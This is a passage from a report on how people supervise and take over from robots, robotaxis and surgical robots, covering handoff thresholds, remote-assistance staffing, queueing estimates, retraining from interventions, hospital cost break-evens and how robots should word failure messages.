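Neither licensing nor network delay, both of which Markey's office asks about, is a very convincing explanation so far. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US driving licences work abroad. A picture that is a few hundred milliseconds out of date also makes little difference when a bus stands still with its arms out long enough for four cars to pass it. Seeing only a still picture might matter more, because a flashing light can be dark in any one frame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account doesn't describe what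 the agent saw.

Every company in the Senate report claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice would make the car hit something, because the car can detect the obstacle. But the road past the bus may have been clear. Driving on was dangerous and illegal because of what the lights and stop arms meant, and the car had requested help interpreting those signals.

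A car can still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose its software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the vehicle is a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.6 × 0.05)/(0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95),

or about 7 per cent. Waiting is then the better choice if passing a loading bus is more than about 13 times as bad as waiting without need, which it surely is. A second agent who also answered "no" would reduce the chance to about 0.4 per cent, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two people who look at the same bad picture probably don't.

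These numbers are invented, but they support treating the two possible answers differently. An answer that keeps the car stopped can take effect at once, while one that releases it from a legal or safety restriction should need stronger evidence, such as a second person's judgment or a fresh view from another camera. Delivery robots could follow the same rule by waiting as soon as they are told to, but requiring confirmation before they act on an answer such as "the gap beside the bed is wide enough."

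Bad remote advice may not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses, since NTSB describes a remote answer only in the case of 12 January. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports at least 19 illegal passes before the company's December recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further one on 25 March. The passes before the recall suggest that the car in the January case had good reason to ask for help with a school bus.

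### Giving control back

Engineers have paid more attention to when a person should take over than to when the robot should resume. The two decisions need different tests, because taking over depends on whether the robot is failing, while handing back control requires judging whether it will succeed from its new position, which it may never have reached by itself.

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested a system that decides when a two-armed robot should hand control to an operator and when it should take control back. The system compares the camera images and the policy's planned motion with recordings of successful runs. While the operator has control, the policy keeps planning without moving the arms, so the system can check whether the plans have become sensible again.

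The policy must meet a stricter test to regain control than to keep it. Tang and Zhi based the thresholds on scores from six successful demonstrations that they had kept out of training. The operator takes over when the policy's score on either measure falls among the worst 5 per cent of those scores. To regain control, the policy must stay out of the worst 30 per cent on both measures. Each condition must hold for two checks in a row before control changes hands. Using separate thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth when a score hovers around a single value.

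In the handoff test, the robot had to open the lid of a box. The researchers moved the box 5 centimetres in ten runs, which made the robot miss, and left it alone in ten others. AutoIntervene transferred control to the operator and back at the right time in all ten disturbed runs and never interrupted a normal one. A rival method that used one threshold for both directions caught eight of the ten failures, but only 16 per cent of its takeovers were valid, and it interrupted nine of the ten normal runs. With its shorter wait before returning control, it never did so correctly.

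A version that checked the images but not the planned motion still caught nine of the ten failures. However, it returned control correctly in only five of those nine. The scene could look normal again before the policy had a sound plan for it. An operator who returns control because the robot "looks fine" could make the same mistake.

With only ten disturbed runs, the true success rate could be as low as 69 per cent. Tang and Zhi also adapted the rival methods to their own robot, and tested all of them on one task with one kind of disturbance. Their evidence that people return control too late is broader, covering seven tasks. They collected corrections for retraining in two ways, with control switching either automatically or when the operator chose. After two rounds, the automatic method had used about a third less operator time, and the resulting policies succeeded in 80 per cent of trials,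 compared with 69 per cent when operators chose. Tang and Zhi attribute this to operators keeping control after the robot could have managed alone.

In the lift, a return test would check what the policy plans to do with the mirror still in view. If it plans to back out, the robot would face the same problem again in a worse place, so the operator has to change something before releasing the robot, for example by marking the back wall on its map.

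### Recovery after a takeover

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, studied the use of an AI model as the supervisor. In their system, RoboHarness-Zero, GPT-6 Astra watches a robot policy during simulated household tasks. If the policy stalls, Astra first rewords the instruction, which resembles advice. If the robot then fails physically twice, Astra may move it directly for a limited time before handing control back.

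Supervision raised the number of completed tasks from 115 to 141 out of 200. It rescued 37 failures but lost 11 tasks that the policy had completed alone. Astra had intervened in all 11 of these, and in 46 of the 48 tasks that failed both with and without supervision. Shen and colleagues conclude that supervision broke down after Astra intervened, so detecting the trouble was easier than fixing it.

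The failures show what matters when control returns to the robot. In three of the lost tasks, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. In five other handoffs, the policy could not find or select its target from where Astra had left the robot. RoboHarness-Zero was meant to prevent this by placing the robot with the target visible and within reach, repeating the current instruction and checking progress soon after the return. A person driving the delivery robot could follow the same procedure and leave it facing along the corridor instead of into a corner.

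When Astra only reworded the instruction, 19 of 31 tasks succeeded, compared with 20 of 65 when it took over. Takeovers usually followed harder failures, so this difference doesn't show that rewording works better. The 11 lost tasks also don't prove that interventions caused the losses. All 11 failed again when the same policy ran without a supervisor and with its original instruction repeated at intervals, so some may have succeeded by luck the first time.

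The more reliable a robot is, the fewer mistakes its supervisor can make before supervision does more harm than good. If a policy succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks and the supervisor rescues 43.5 per cent of its failures, the rescues add about 2.2 successes per 100 tasks. Supervision then lowers the overall success rate if the supervisor spoils more than about 2 per cent of the tasks that would have gone well.

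The experiment can't show how well human supervisors would perform because Astra, unlike a person, doesn't get bored or need to remember where the brake is. The limit on each task also counted only the robot's movements. It left out the wait for Astra's replies, which took up 87 per cent of the running time and would have been long enough for the doors of a real lift to close.

### When hand and robot don't match

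When an operator controls a robot arm by moving their own, the robot's arm can jump at the moment of transfer. If the robot copies the position of the operator's hand, and that hand is 20 centimetres higher than the robot's, the arm will jerk upwards as soon as the operator takes over.

AutoIntervene prevents this by moving the operator's control arms along with the robot while the policy is in charge, so they already match when control changes. This is harder with a humanoid robot, because its operator wears motion-capture equipment and can't be moved by motors. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, a supervisor pauses the policy, and the operator looks through a headset and copies the robot's pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control, and a filter smooths out any remaining difference.

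Even highly skilled operators hesitated after taking control. Some pulled the robot's hand back or spent time getting used to its position before they made progress. When the researchers trained a policy to imitate these interventions directly, it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained without them, and it often hesitated too. *ROVE* doesn't measure how long operators take to adjust. Its recordings also leave out the pause before the switch, so takeover times calculated from them would be too short.

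A wheeled robot has a simpler version of this problem. If the operator is already pushing the joystick forward when control transfers, the robot lurches. The software can prevent this by waiting until the stick is centred before it hands over control. When control returns to the robot, the policy should discard any motion it had planned before the takeover and plan again from the robot's current position.

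### When stopping does harm

Surgery has fewer points where a robot can safely stop and wait for a surgeon. It can wait after closing a clip on a blood vessel and withdrawing its instrument, but not when it is halfway through cutting an unclipped artery.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains that surgical researchers often describe autonomy on a six-level scale borrowed from cars, from 0 (fully manual control) to 5 (complete autonomy). At the levels in between, a robot may carry out a task the surgeon has chosen, or propose a plan for the surgeon to approve. Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. At that level the surgeon makes every movement, so there is nothing to take over. As the level rises, the surgeon does less before an emergency and becomes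 more like Bainbridge's plant operator.

Shared control can avoid a sudden switch by giving the robot's commands less weight as its confidence falls. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes this approach in a system called STAR. The approach depends on accurate estimates of the robot's confidence, and the surgeon must be able to tell at each moment how much of the motion they control.

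The most advanced demonstration of autonomy in a long surgical step is SRT-H, which a team led by Johns Hopkins University published in 2025. One part of the system gives instructions and corrections in words, and another turns them into motion. The system successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders in the test, outside the body and without human intervention. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 37 per cent. Organs outside the body don't bleed or move with breathing, so the experiment couldn't test the emergencies in which a surgeon would most need to take over.

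*ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same part of the operation on 34 pig gallbladders, divides it into 17 tasks. It includes recovery manoeuvres as well as good demonstrations, so a robot can learn to correct some errors itself. Dividing the work into tasks could also help with handoffs, because surgeons could mark in advance where the robot can wait and require someone to be ready before it continues.

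### Who takes over if the link fails

Surgeons have had to plan for a similar problem in remote surgery, where the robot has no autonomy and the surgeon may be thousands of kilometres away. If the connection fails, someone beside the patient has to take control.

Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, require a qualified surgeon at the patient's hospital who can perform the procedure or control bleeding. For a high-risk operation, this surgeon must be in the operating room during the critical parts. For other operations, the surgeon only needs to be on site and available. High-risk operations include those with more than a 1.5 per cent chance of major bleeding that requires a transfusion.

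Under the guidance, the teams plan most of the handoff before the operation begins. Both sites agree on an emergency plan and use the pre-operation briefing to name the key decision maker for each type of emergency. In full remote surgery, the remote surgeon is responsible for the patient, but a designated emergency practitioner responds in an emergency. The teams use simulation to practise handling a lost connection, emergency bleeding and detaching the robot, both before they start a programme and at intervals afterwards. This rehearsal is also the best available answer to Bainbridge's problem of skills that people rarely use.

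The network has to keep the total delay below 300 milliseconds, and ideally below 200. A link with Waymo's US delay of 150 milliseconds each way would reach the upper limit. The guidance also includes a target of 99.999 per cent uptime, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. If that time were split into five one-minute outages, an outage would begin during about one in 900 two-hour operations.

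A surgeon on site is more likely to be needed for medical reasons than because of a network outage. Fong and colleagues report that surgeons convert fewer than 2 per cent of robotic gallbladder removals to another method, but about 10 per cent of operations to remove the head of the pancreas. Even a rate of 1 per cent would be about nine times the rate of outages in the example. Someone would therefore still need to be beside the patient even if the network never failed.

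EAU's *ERUS25 Day 2* reports that surgeons at a 2025 congress discussed an objection: if a fully trained robotic surgeon is standing by, why doesn't that surgeon operate? The wording of the guidance partly answers this. The local surgeon may be someone who can stop the bleeding but couldn't do the whole operation as well as the remote specialist. That arrangement makes sense as long as controlling the bleeding leaves the patient stable enough for someone to finish the operation later.

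There is little evidence of how well such takeovers work. Fong and colleagues list about 200 remote operations on people. Only two entries, both from a series published in 2003, record a switch to another method, and the reasons were a heart rhythm problem and scar tissue. No entry describes a local surgeon taking over because the link failed. The panel rated the evidence for requiring a local surgeon as low, though 92 per cent voted for the requirement. Some authors work for companies that make surgical robots, but a manufacturer would be unlikely to invent such a costly safeguard.

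According to the news site Libnanews, guidelines from the Japan Surgical Society have the surgeon or the local team suspend or stop the operation if safety is no longer assured. Letting either side stop is sensible if stopping is safe. But with a clamp on an artery, each side might wait for the other to decide what happens next, so it is better to name one person to decide in each kind of emergency. In March 2026, a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar. The local health authority announced that the operation had gone well, but the public announcements did not include the plan for a lost connection.

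## How much human time does a fleet need, and does it fall?

A remote operation with a second surgeon on standby uses more staff than an ordinary one, since neither surgeon can work elsewhere during it. One person can help several delivery robots, because a parked robot can wait. The number of robots one person can support depends on how often the robots need help, how long each case takes, and whether requests arrive one at a time or together. In experiments, robots that learn from past interventions need fewer of them, but the hours of human work may fall much less than the number of interventions.

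### Robots per operator

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT/IT + 1,

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long a person takes to get it going again. If a robot works for two hours between requests and each request takes three minutes, its fan-out is 120/3 + 1 = 41. Each robot then needs the operator for three minutes in every 123, so 41 robots fill the operator's time exactly. A fleet of 100 would need 2.4 operators.

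This is optimistic because it assumes that requests never overlap, that the operator notices each one at once, and that the operator never takes a break. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested the first two assumptions by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Solving a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average. Drones also waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds while the operator was free but hadn't noticed the problem.

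Cummings and Mitchell added these waits (WT) to the formula, making it NT/(IT + WT) + 1. This cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

The revised formula counts the time a robot spends waiting as operator work. This makes it too strict for robots that send requests to a queue, because an operator can help one robot while another waits. If a robot can detect its own problem, an alarm should also shorten the time before the operator notices it. These unnoticed delays were the largest part of the waiting.

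Olsen and Goodrich argue in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that the effort per robot rises with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They also point out that slowing a robot can raise its neglect time. A delivery robot that drove at half speed might go twice as long between requests, and its fan-out would nearly double, but it would deliver half as much.

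### Waiting for a free operator

Queueing theory can estimate how long robots wait when requests overlap. If 100 robots each ask for help once in two hours, 50 requests arrive per hour. At three minutes each, they make 2.5 hours of work for every hour that passes, so two operators would fall further and further behind. The average wait with more operators is

C/(cμ − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per hour (50), c is the number of operators, μ is the number of cases each can finish per hour (20), and C is the chance that they are all busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out C for telephone exchanges in 1917. With a = λ/μ and B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a), it is

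C = B/(B + Σ aᵏ/k!),

summed over k from 0 to c − 1. This gives:

| Operators | Chance that all are busy | Average wait | Share of time each is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 4.2 minutes | 83% |
| 4 | 32% | 38 seconds | 63% |
| 5 | 13% | 9 seconds | 50% |

The fourth operator makes the most difference to the longest waits. About 6 per cent of requests wait more than 15 minutes with three operators, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 with four.

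The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, any operator can take any case, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. If every case took exactly three minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long. The formula also keeps the request rate at 50 an hour even when several robots are already stuck. A waiting robot can't make another request, and allowing for this reduces the average wait to about two and a half minutes with three operators and 30 seconds with four.

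Three operators might be too few even if the laboratory could accept a four-minute wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's simulation of operators who share a group of robots also suggests that people may be more effective below full capacity.

Small fleets use operators inefficiently. A hospital with four of these robots would get two requests an hour, so a dedicated operator would be idle 90 per cent of the time. If 25 such hospitals shared one centre, they could manage with four operators at a time instead of 25. But an operator who serves 25 buildings knows none of them well, and if finding out where the robot is adds one minute to each case, the average wait with four operators rises from about 40 seconds to four minutes.

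### When every robot asks at once

The assumption that requests are independent fails when many robots need help for the same reason. If the service that connects the robots to their lifts fails and all 100 ask for help together, four operators have 25 cases each and need 75 minutes to clear them. The average robot waits about 36 minutes. Clearing the backlog in 15 minutes would take 20 operators, who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

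Even in a large fleet, simultaneous requests can overwhelm the operators. If requests are independent, 1,000 robots need only 28 operators to keep the average wait below half a minute, or 36 if each operator is to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. But if all 1,000 robots ask for help at once, 36 operators need more than 80 minutes to handle the requests.

Waymo ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, the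 cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests for confirmation formed a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion.

Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a rough calculation suggests that timing mattered more than the total. Two months later, Waymo had 70 agents on duty. Even if every one of 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second question, that many agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes. That would be a modest amount of work spread over a day, but a car at a junction needs its answer within seconds, and the lights went out in many places at once.

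Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who sees only one car's request can't tell which car to move first.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Removing some of these checks immediately saves human time, but it is an improvement only if the cars don't make more mistakes at dark junctions.

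On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, many in the middle of the road, and couldn't move. Local police attributed this to a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). One passenger's screen said that staff should arrive in five minutes, according to AP. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and eventually got out alone. Another passenger needed half an hour to reach a representative, according to a journalist's post quoted in ForkLog's *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents* (2026).

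Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the failure stopped up to a tenth of them. Someone has to go to each car that can't move. If there were 20 crews and each car took half an hour, the last passenger would wait two hours for help to arrive. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that system-wide failures may be harder for fleet operators than isolated accidents. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) lists similar traffic blockages in San Antonio, Los Angeles and Atlanta.

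For a hospital, the cheapest protection is to treat requests with a shared cause as one case. When the lifts fail, software can group the 100 requests, and one operator can tell every robot to park. The queue should then put urgent loads first. If ten robots are carrying blood, four operators can deal with all ten within nine minutes. If they took requests in order of arrival, a blood sample might wait more than an hour behind less urgent loads such as gloves. The operators would still need porters on site to carry the ten tubes, and a centre in another city can't supply them.

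### Staffing in practice

In February 2026, Waymo had 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 employees working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. About half of the agents are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

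Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help, but its totals put an upper limit on the time agents spend helping them. Waymo reported in the same statement that its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. That includes idle time and the work of the team that deals with collisions, so the average time spent on requests must be lower.

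China's transport ministry was much more cautious in its December 2023 guidelines, which required at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, and it provides spare staff for when more cars than usual need help. But it doesn't let a company reduce staff as its cars need less help, and even one operator per car couldn't have moved the cars in Wuhan if the failure had cut off remote commands.

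Driving vehicles remotely takes far more people than giving them remote advice. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), operators drive trucks remotely and switch to another truck when one is parked. One operator for every two trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes. The fleet needs fewer operators than trucks only because of the gaps between trips, since an operator can't leave a moving truck.

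*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) estimated that a fleet of driverless taxis would need far fewer than one remote operator per car if each car drove 70,000 miles a year, like a New York taxi. The paper based the rate of help requests on Cruise's 2018 disengagement reports from California, which left out remote advice and so probably understate the operators' work.

The most detailed figures for a fleet of robots that handle objects come from Japanese convenience stores. The Tokyo company Telexistence has robots restocking shelves in the back rooms of more than 300 stores. About 60 people in Manila monitor them around the clock, according to a Rest of World article quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover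 it. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* adds that the workers intervene about 4 per cent of the time and earn between $250 and $315 a month. Each operator handles up to 50 robots at once, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator.

The figures of 4 per cent and 50 robots are hard to reconcile. If each robot needs hands-on help for 4 per cent of its working time, 50 robots need two people. If the 4 per cent refers to items, a robot that moves 1,000 bottles and cans a day, the maximum The Robot Report gives, needs help 40 times a day, and an operator with 50 such robots would get a request every 43 seconds. NVIDIA, which supplies hardware for the robots, gives a success rate of more than 98 per cent. At 98 per cent, a request would still come about every minute and a half. Fifty is therefore more likely to be how many robots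 one person can watch on a quiet shift than how many they can help on a busy one.

The size of the workforce gives a better estimate. Sixty people working 40 hours a week provide about 1.1 hours a day for each of 300 robots. Telexistence claims that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day, according to Robotics & Innovation's *Telexistence restocking robot rolls out to hundreds of Japanese convenience stores*. If the figure is one hour, the robots save no human time, and the benefit comes from moving the work to people who earn less than $2 an hour. This estimate assumes one robot per store and counts all 60 people as helpers, although they spend some of their time training the systems meant to replace them.

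### How an intervention becomes training data

A correction is useful training data because it starts where the policy went wrong. The original demonstrations mostly show a person doing the task well, so they contain few examples of how to get out of trouble. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a system for robot arms that collects such examples in six steps:

1. Several robots work at the same time, and a failure detector compares each run with the original demonstrations.
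2. When a run drifts too far from all of them, the robot's software puts a request in a queue, and the system assigns it to a free operator.
3. If the scene is beyond repair, for example because a cup of marbles has tipped over, the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back.
4. The operator takes control, and the system records the camera images and the operator's movements.
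5. After a round of trials, engineers add the recordings to the original demonstrations and retrain the policy.
6. The robots run the new policy, and its failures provide the data for the next round.

Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier method that requires a person to watch the robot all the time. They used four tasks, including hanging a mug on a holder and folding a towel. Each task began with 50 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of trials with retraining between rounds. The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius.

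ARMADA started from a higher intervention rate because its robots move back and wait for a person to restore the scene. That left more room to improve, so a larger fall doesn't necessarily mean a lower final rate. The evidence that the policies themselves improved is better. ARMADA raised success rates by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times as much as Sirius did. The gains were noticeably smaller without the step that moves the robot back. ARMADA's operators also didn't have to watch every run, which saved time that the intervention rate may not capture.

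After retraining, the policy still misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply the gripper had closed on a cup. Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections alone can't fix these errors because the policy doesn't perceive the scene accurately enough. A delivery robot that can't tell a mirror from a doorway may have the same problem, and a better sensor might help it more than another hundred rescues.

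*ROVE* marks where operators' hesitation after a takeover ends and steady progress begins, so that a humanoid robot doesn't learn the hesitation. It trains a second network to estimate how promising each situation is, and uses those estimates to favour the recorded movements that brought the task closer to completion. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing a whiteboard, and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for putting bread into a toaster. These figures don't measure how much operator time the robot still needed.

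A robot can also learn when to ask for help without getting better at the task. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) simulates a campus delivery robot. At a door or road crossing, the robot can leave the action to a person, ask for approval, act while a person watches, or act alone. It uses past approvals, refusals and overrides to predict how the person will respond, then picks the option with the lowest expected penalty.

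At first, the robot considers only whether a door is open or closed. If a person approves half of its requests to open closed doors, the answers look random. The software takes this as a sign that the person is considering something the robot isn't, and searches the robot's other sensor data for a feature that explains the answers. It might find that the person approves light doors and refuses heavy ones. The robot can then stop asking about light doors.

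When the deliveries varied, this robot learned to choose the best option in nearly all situations. A version that couldn't add features improved only slightly and kept asking at the same rate. Variety mattered as well as the amount of feedback, because a robot that repeated a single route met only one crossing and never learned which crossings were dangerous. The people in this experiment were simulated too, and their answers were consistent except for a 5 per cent chance of a random one. Real nurses may disagree about which doors a robot should open, and then no sensor reading will explain their answers.

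### Why savings can stall

Retraining tends to remove the easy cases first, because they are common and provide plenty of examples. A fleet might need 100 interventions a week, 80 taking two minutes each and 20 taking 15, for a total of 460 minutes. If retraining eliminates nine-tenths of the two-minute cases, interventions fall by 72 per cent, but human time falls by only 31 per cent, to 316 minutes. The average intervention then takes 11 minutes, up from under five.

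Operators also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, because they have fewer easy cases on which to learn the controls and the buildings. If the hard cases then take 20 minutes instead of 15, the total rises to 416 minutes, only 10 per cent less than the original time.

A company is likely to use a better robot in harder places, as Waymo did when it expanded onto freeways. If the imagined fleet adds a route with ten more hard cases a week, its total human time rises to 616 minutes, well above the starting total. The route may still be worth adding if it brings enough extra deliveries, so the company should judge it by human minutes per delivery.

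Learning also slows as the robots improve. When interventions become half as frequent, the same fleet takes twice as long to collect the next hundred corrections. A larger fleet collects them faster. With three robots working in parallel, ARMADA gathered more than twice as much intervention data as it did with one robot in the same time.

Staffing can't fall in proportion to the work either. A centre that covers nights needs at least one person awake at 3 am, even if no robot needs help. It also needs a way to bring in more people quickly when a shared failure stops the whole fleet.

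### A break-even for a hospital

For a hospital, the most expensive help usually comes from its own staff. In this example, four robots together cost $200,000 a year, the lower end of what Serve Robotics expects from each hospital, or $137 per robot per day. Each robot makes 23 deliveries a day, the rate at Deaconess. The other figures are assumptions: staff time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, and each delivery replaces a ten-minute walk but takes two minutes to load and unload.

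| Per robot per day | Staff minutes |
|---|---|
| Walking saved | 230 |
| Loading and unloading | −46 |
| Fee, at $1 a minute | −137 |
| Left to spend on help | 47 |

If an on-site rescue takes eight minutes, including the walk to the robot and the time to get back into other work, the robot breaks even at just under six rescues a day, or about 26 per 100 deliveries. At the Badalona robot's alarm rate, it would need about ten rescues a day, and the hospital would lose $33 a day on each robot, or about $12,000 a year. If retraining halved rescues to five a day, the hospital would gain $7 a day on each robot.

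A hospital that didn't count the time nurses spend helping stuck robots would calculate a gain of about $17,000 a year per robot, however often the robots got stuck. It might not notice the mistake in its accounts, because that time would be spread over dozens of nurses and no budget would list it.

Employing someone to look after the robots makes the cost visible but doesn't remove it. A helper who splits an eight-hour shift evenly among three robots spends 160 minutes on each. If the helper's time costs half as much as a nurse's, each robot costs $80 per shift, the same as ten rescues by nurses.

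Remote help is much cheaper when it works. If an operator costs $30 an hour, a three-minute case costs $1.50. If remote operators could resolve five of the ten daily cases, the cost of help would fall from $80 to $47.50 a day, and the robot would almost break even. The hospital would have to check whether the supplier's fee already covers this service and how many cases remote operators actually resolve without help from ward staff.

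The saved minutes are also worth $1 each only if staff can use them. Ten minutes saved on a quiet night may be worth little, but during a busy morning they may let a nurse stay with a patient. The calculation leaves out the cost of any late blood samples.

The fee matters as much as the rescues. At $400,000 a year, the upper end of Serve's range, it equals the cost of about 12 minutes of staff time per delivery. Making the delivery on foot takes staff ten minutes, so the hospital would lose money even if the robots never needed help.

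## What should a robot say when it fails?

If each of the ten daily rescues in the break-even example took four minutes instead of eight, the hospital would gain $7 a day per robot instead of losing $33. A message can save the nurse the time she spends working out what is wrong, though she still has to walk to the robot. In experiments, people diagnosed a robot's failure much better when its message gave the specific cause. A true but incomplete message led most of them to the same wrong conclusion.

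### From noticing to fixing

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies and sets out the stages a person goes through when a robot fails. The person has to notice a signal, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it and fit it with what they already believe about the robot. They then need a reason to help, and they have to choose an action and be able to carry it out. A problem at any stage can block the later ones.

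Suppose the delivery robot at the lift beeps and displays "Error 47, assistance required". The beep gets a nurse's attention, but she doesn't know what the code means. If she learned it in training, she has probably forgotten it. The message also gives her no reason to leave a patient and no options for what to do. She has to guess what is wrong from the robot's behaviour, and *Helping or watching it happen* notes that users often do this. Guessing is difficult here because a robot stuck at a lift looks much like one waiting for it.

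Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but a tone can't explain why the robot failed. A light works only for people who can see it. A screen can explain more, but people have to come close to read it. A phone can show the same detail privately, but it takes their eyes off the robot. Honig and Oron-Gilad suggest combining them, with a short sound that directs people to a more detailed text. In one experiment they describe, people took a robot's sound to mean that it needed help and its light to show how urgent the need was.

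*Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) compared four ways of explaining failures with 24 people in person. Participants preferred speech to non-verbal and visual cues because it was more humanlike, but that doesn't show that speech gets a robot moving sooner. Most of the experiments in Honig and Oron-Gilad's review also involved one person at a time, whereas in a crowded hospital corridor each person may leave the robot for someone else to help.

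### Three listeners

A visitor, a nurse and a remote operator need different information from the same stopped robot:

| Listener | Within seconds | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Whether it is safe to walk past, and whether the robot needs anything | Everything else |
| On-site helper | Where the robot is, what to do and by when | Why it failed and what it has already tried |
| Remote operator | Whether the robot has stopped safely, what is around it, what to decide and by when | The full log, the route and earlier failures |

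Some robots depend on passers-by for help. *Jetsons-style robots are invading Chicago-area hospitals, amid worker shortage* (Schencker, 2022) describes Moxi robots at Elmhurst Hospital that hadn't yet learned to use the lifts, so they waited beside them and asked aloud for assistance. This is reasonable for something anyone can do, such as pressing a button, but it would be a poor way to get a drawer of medicines opened. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite an experiment in which a spoken greeting attracted more attention than a simple tone but made people no more likely to do what the robot asked.

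If the robot doesn't need a passer-by's help, its screen can read "Waiting for a lift. Please walk past." An error code might make visitors stop and look for staff.

### "Error 47", rewritten

A useful message has six parts: what the robot was doing, what went wrong, how sure it is of the cause, what it needs, how urgent that is, and what it will do if nobody answers. Suppose the robot that can't enter the mirrored lifts stopped at 10:10, and the laboratory needs the sample by 10:40. A nurse could get this message on her phone:

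> Please come to the third-floor lifts. The delivery robot has a blood sample due in the laboratory by 10:40 and can't enter a lift. It detects something in every lift, probably a reflection. If the lift is empty, press "Clear" on the robot's screen. If nobody comes by 10:25, the robot will call the nurse in charge to have the sample carried down.

A remote operator needs a different one:

> Robot 3 is parked at the wall in the third-floor lift lobby. It is carrying a blood sample due at the laboratory at 10:40. It has missed three lifts because its detector reported another robot inside each time. This is probably a reflection, but that is not confirmed. Live views and the last 20 seconds of video are attached. Would you like to mark the back wall as a mirror or send a porter? If no one answers by 10:15, the request will go to the ward. The code is 47.

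The nurse's message starts with the action because she may read only the first line. She doesn't need a video, since she can look into the lift herself. The operator can't, so he or she needs the pictures before choosing what to do. The code is still useful to a technician, so it goes at the end. The 10:25 deadline leaves someone five minutes to reach the robot and ten to walk to the laboratory.

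Both messages limit the choices, because people take longer to decide when they have more options. Neither uses "I". Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a study in which people rated a conversational robot as more capable than one with plain, functional speech until it made a mistake, and as less capable afterward.

The robot should say "probably" based on how past reports of this kind turned out, not on the model's stated confidence. If 40 of the last 50 such reports turned out to be reflections, "probably" is justified.

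### Which explanations help

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what non-experts need to know to help a robot. They analysed results from 70 people who watched a simulated robot fail to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each person diagnosed six failures without an explanation and suggested a remedy for each, then did the same for 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

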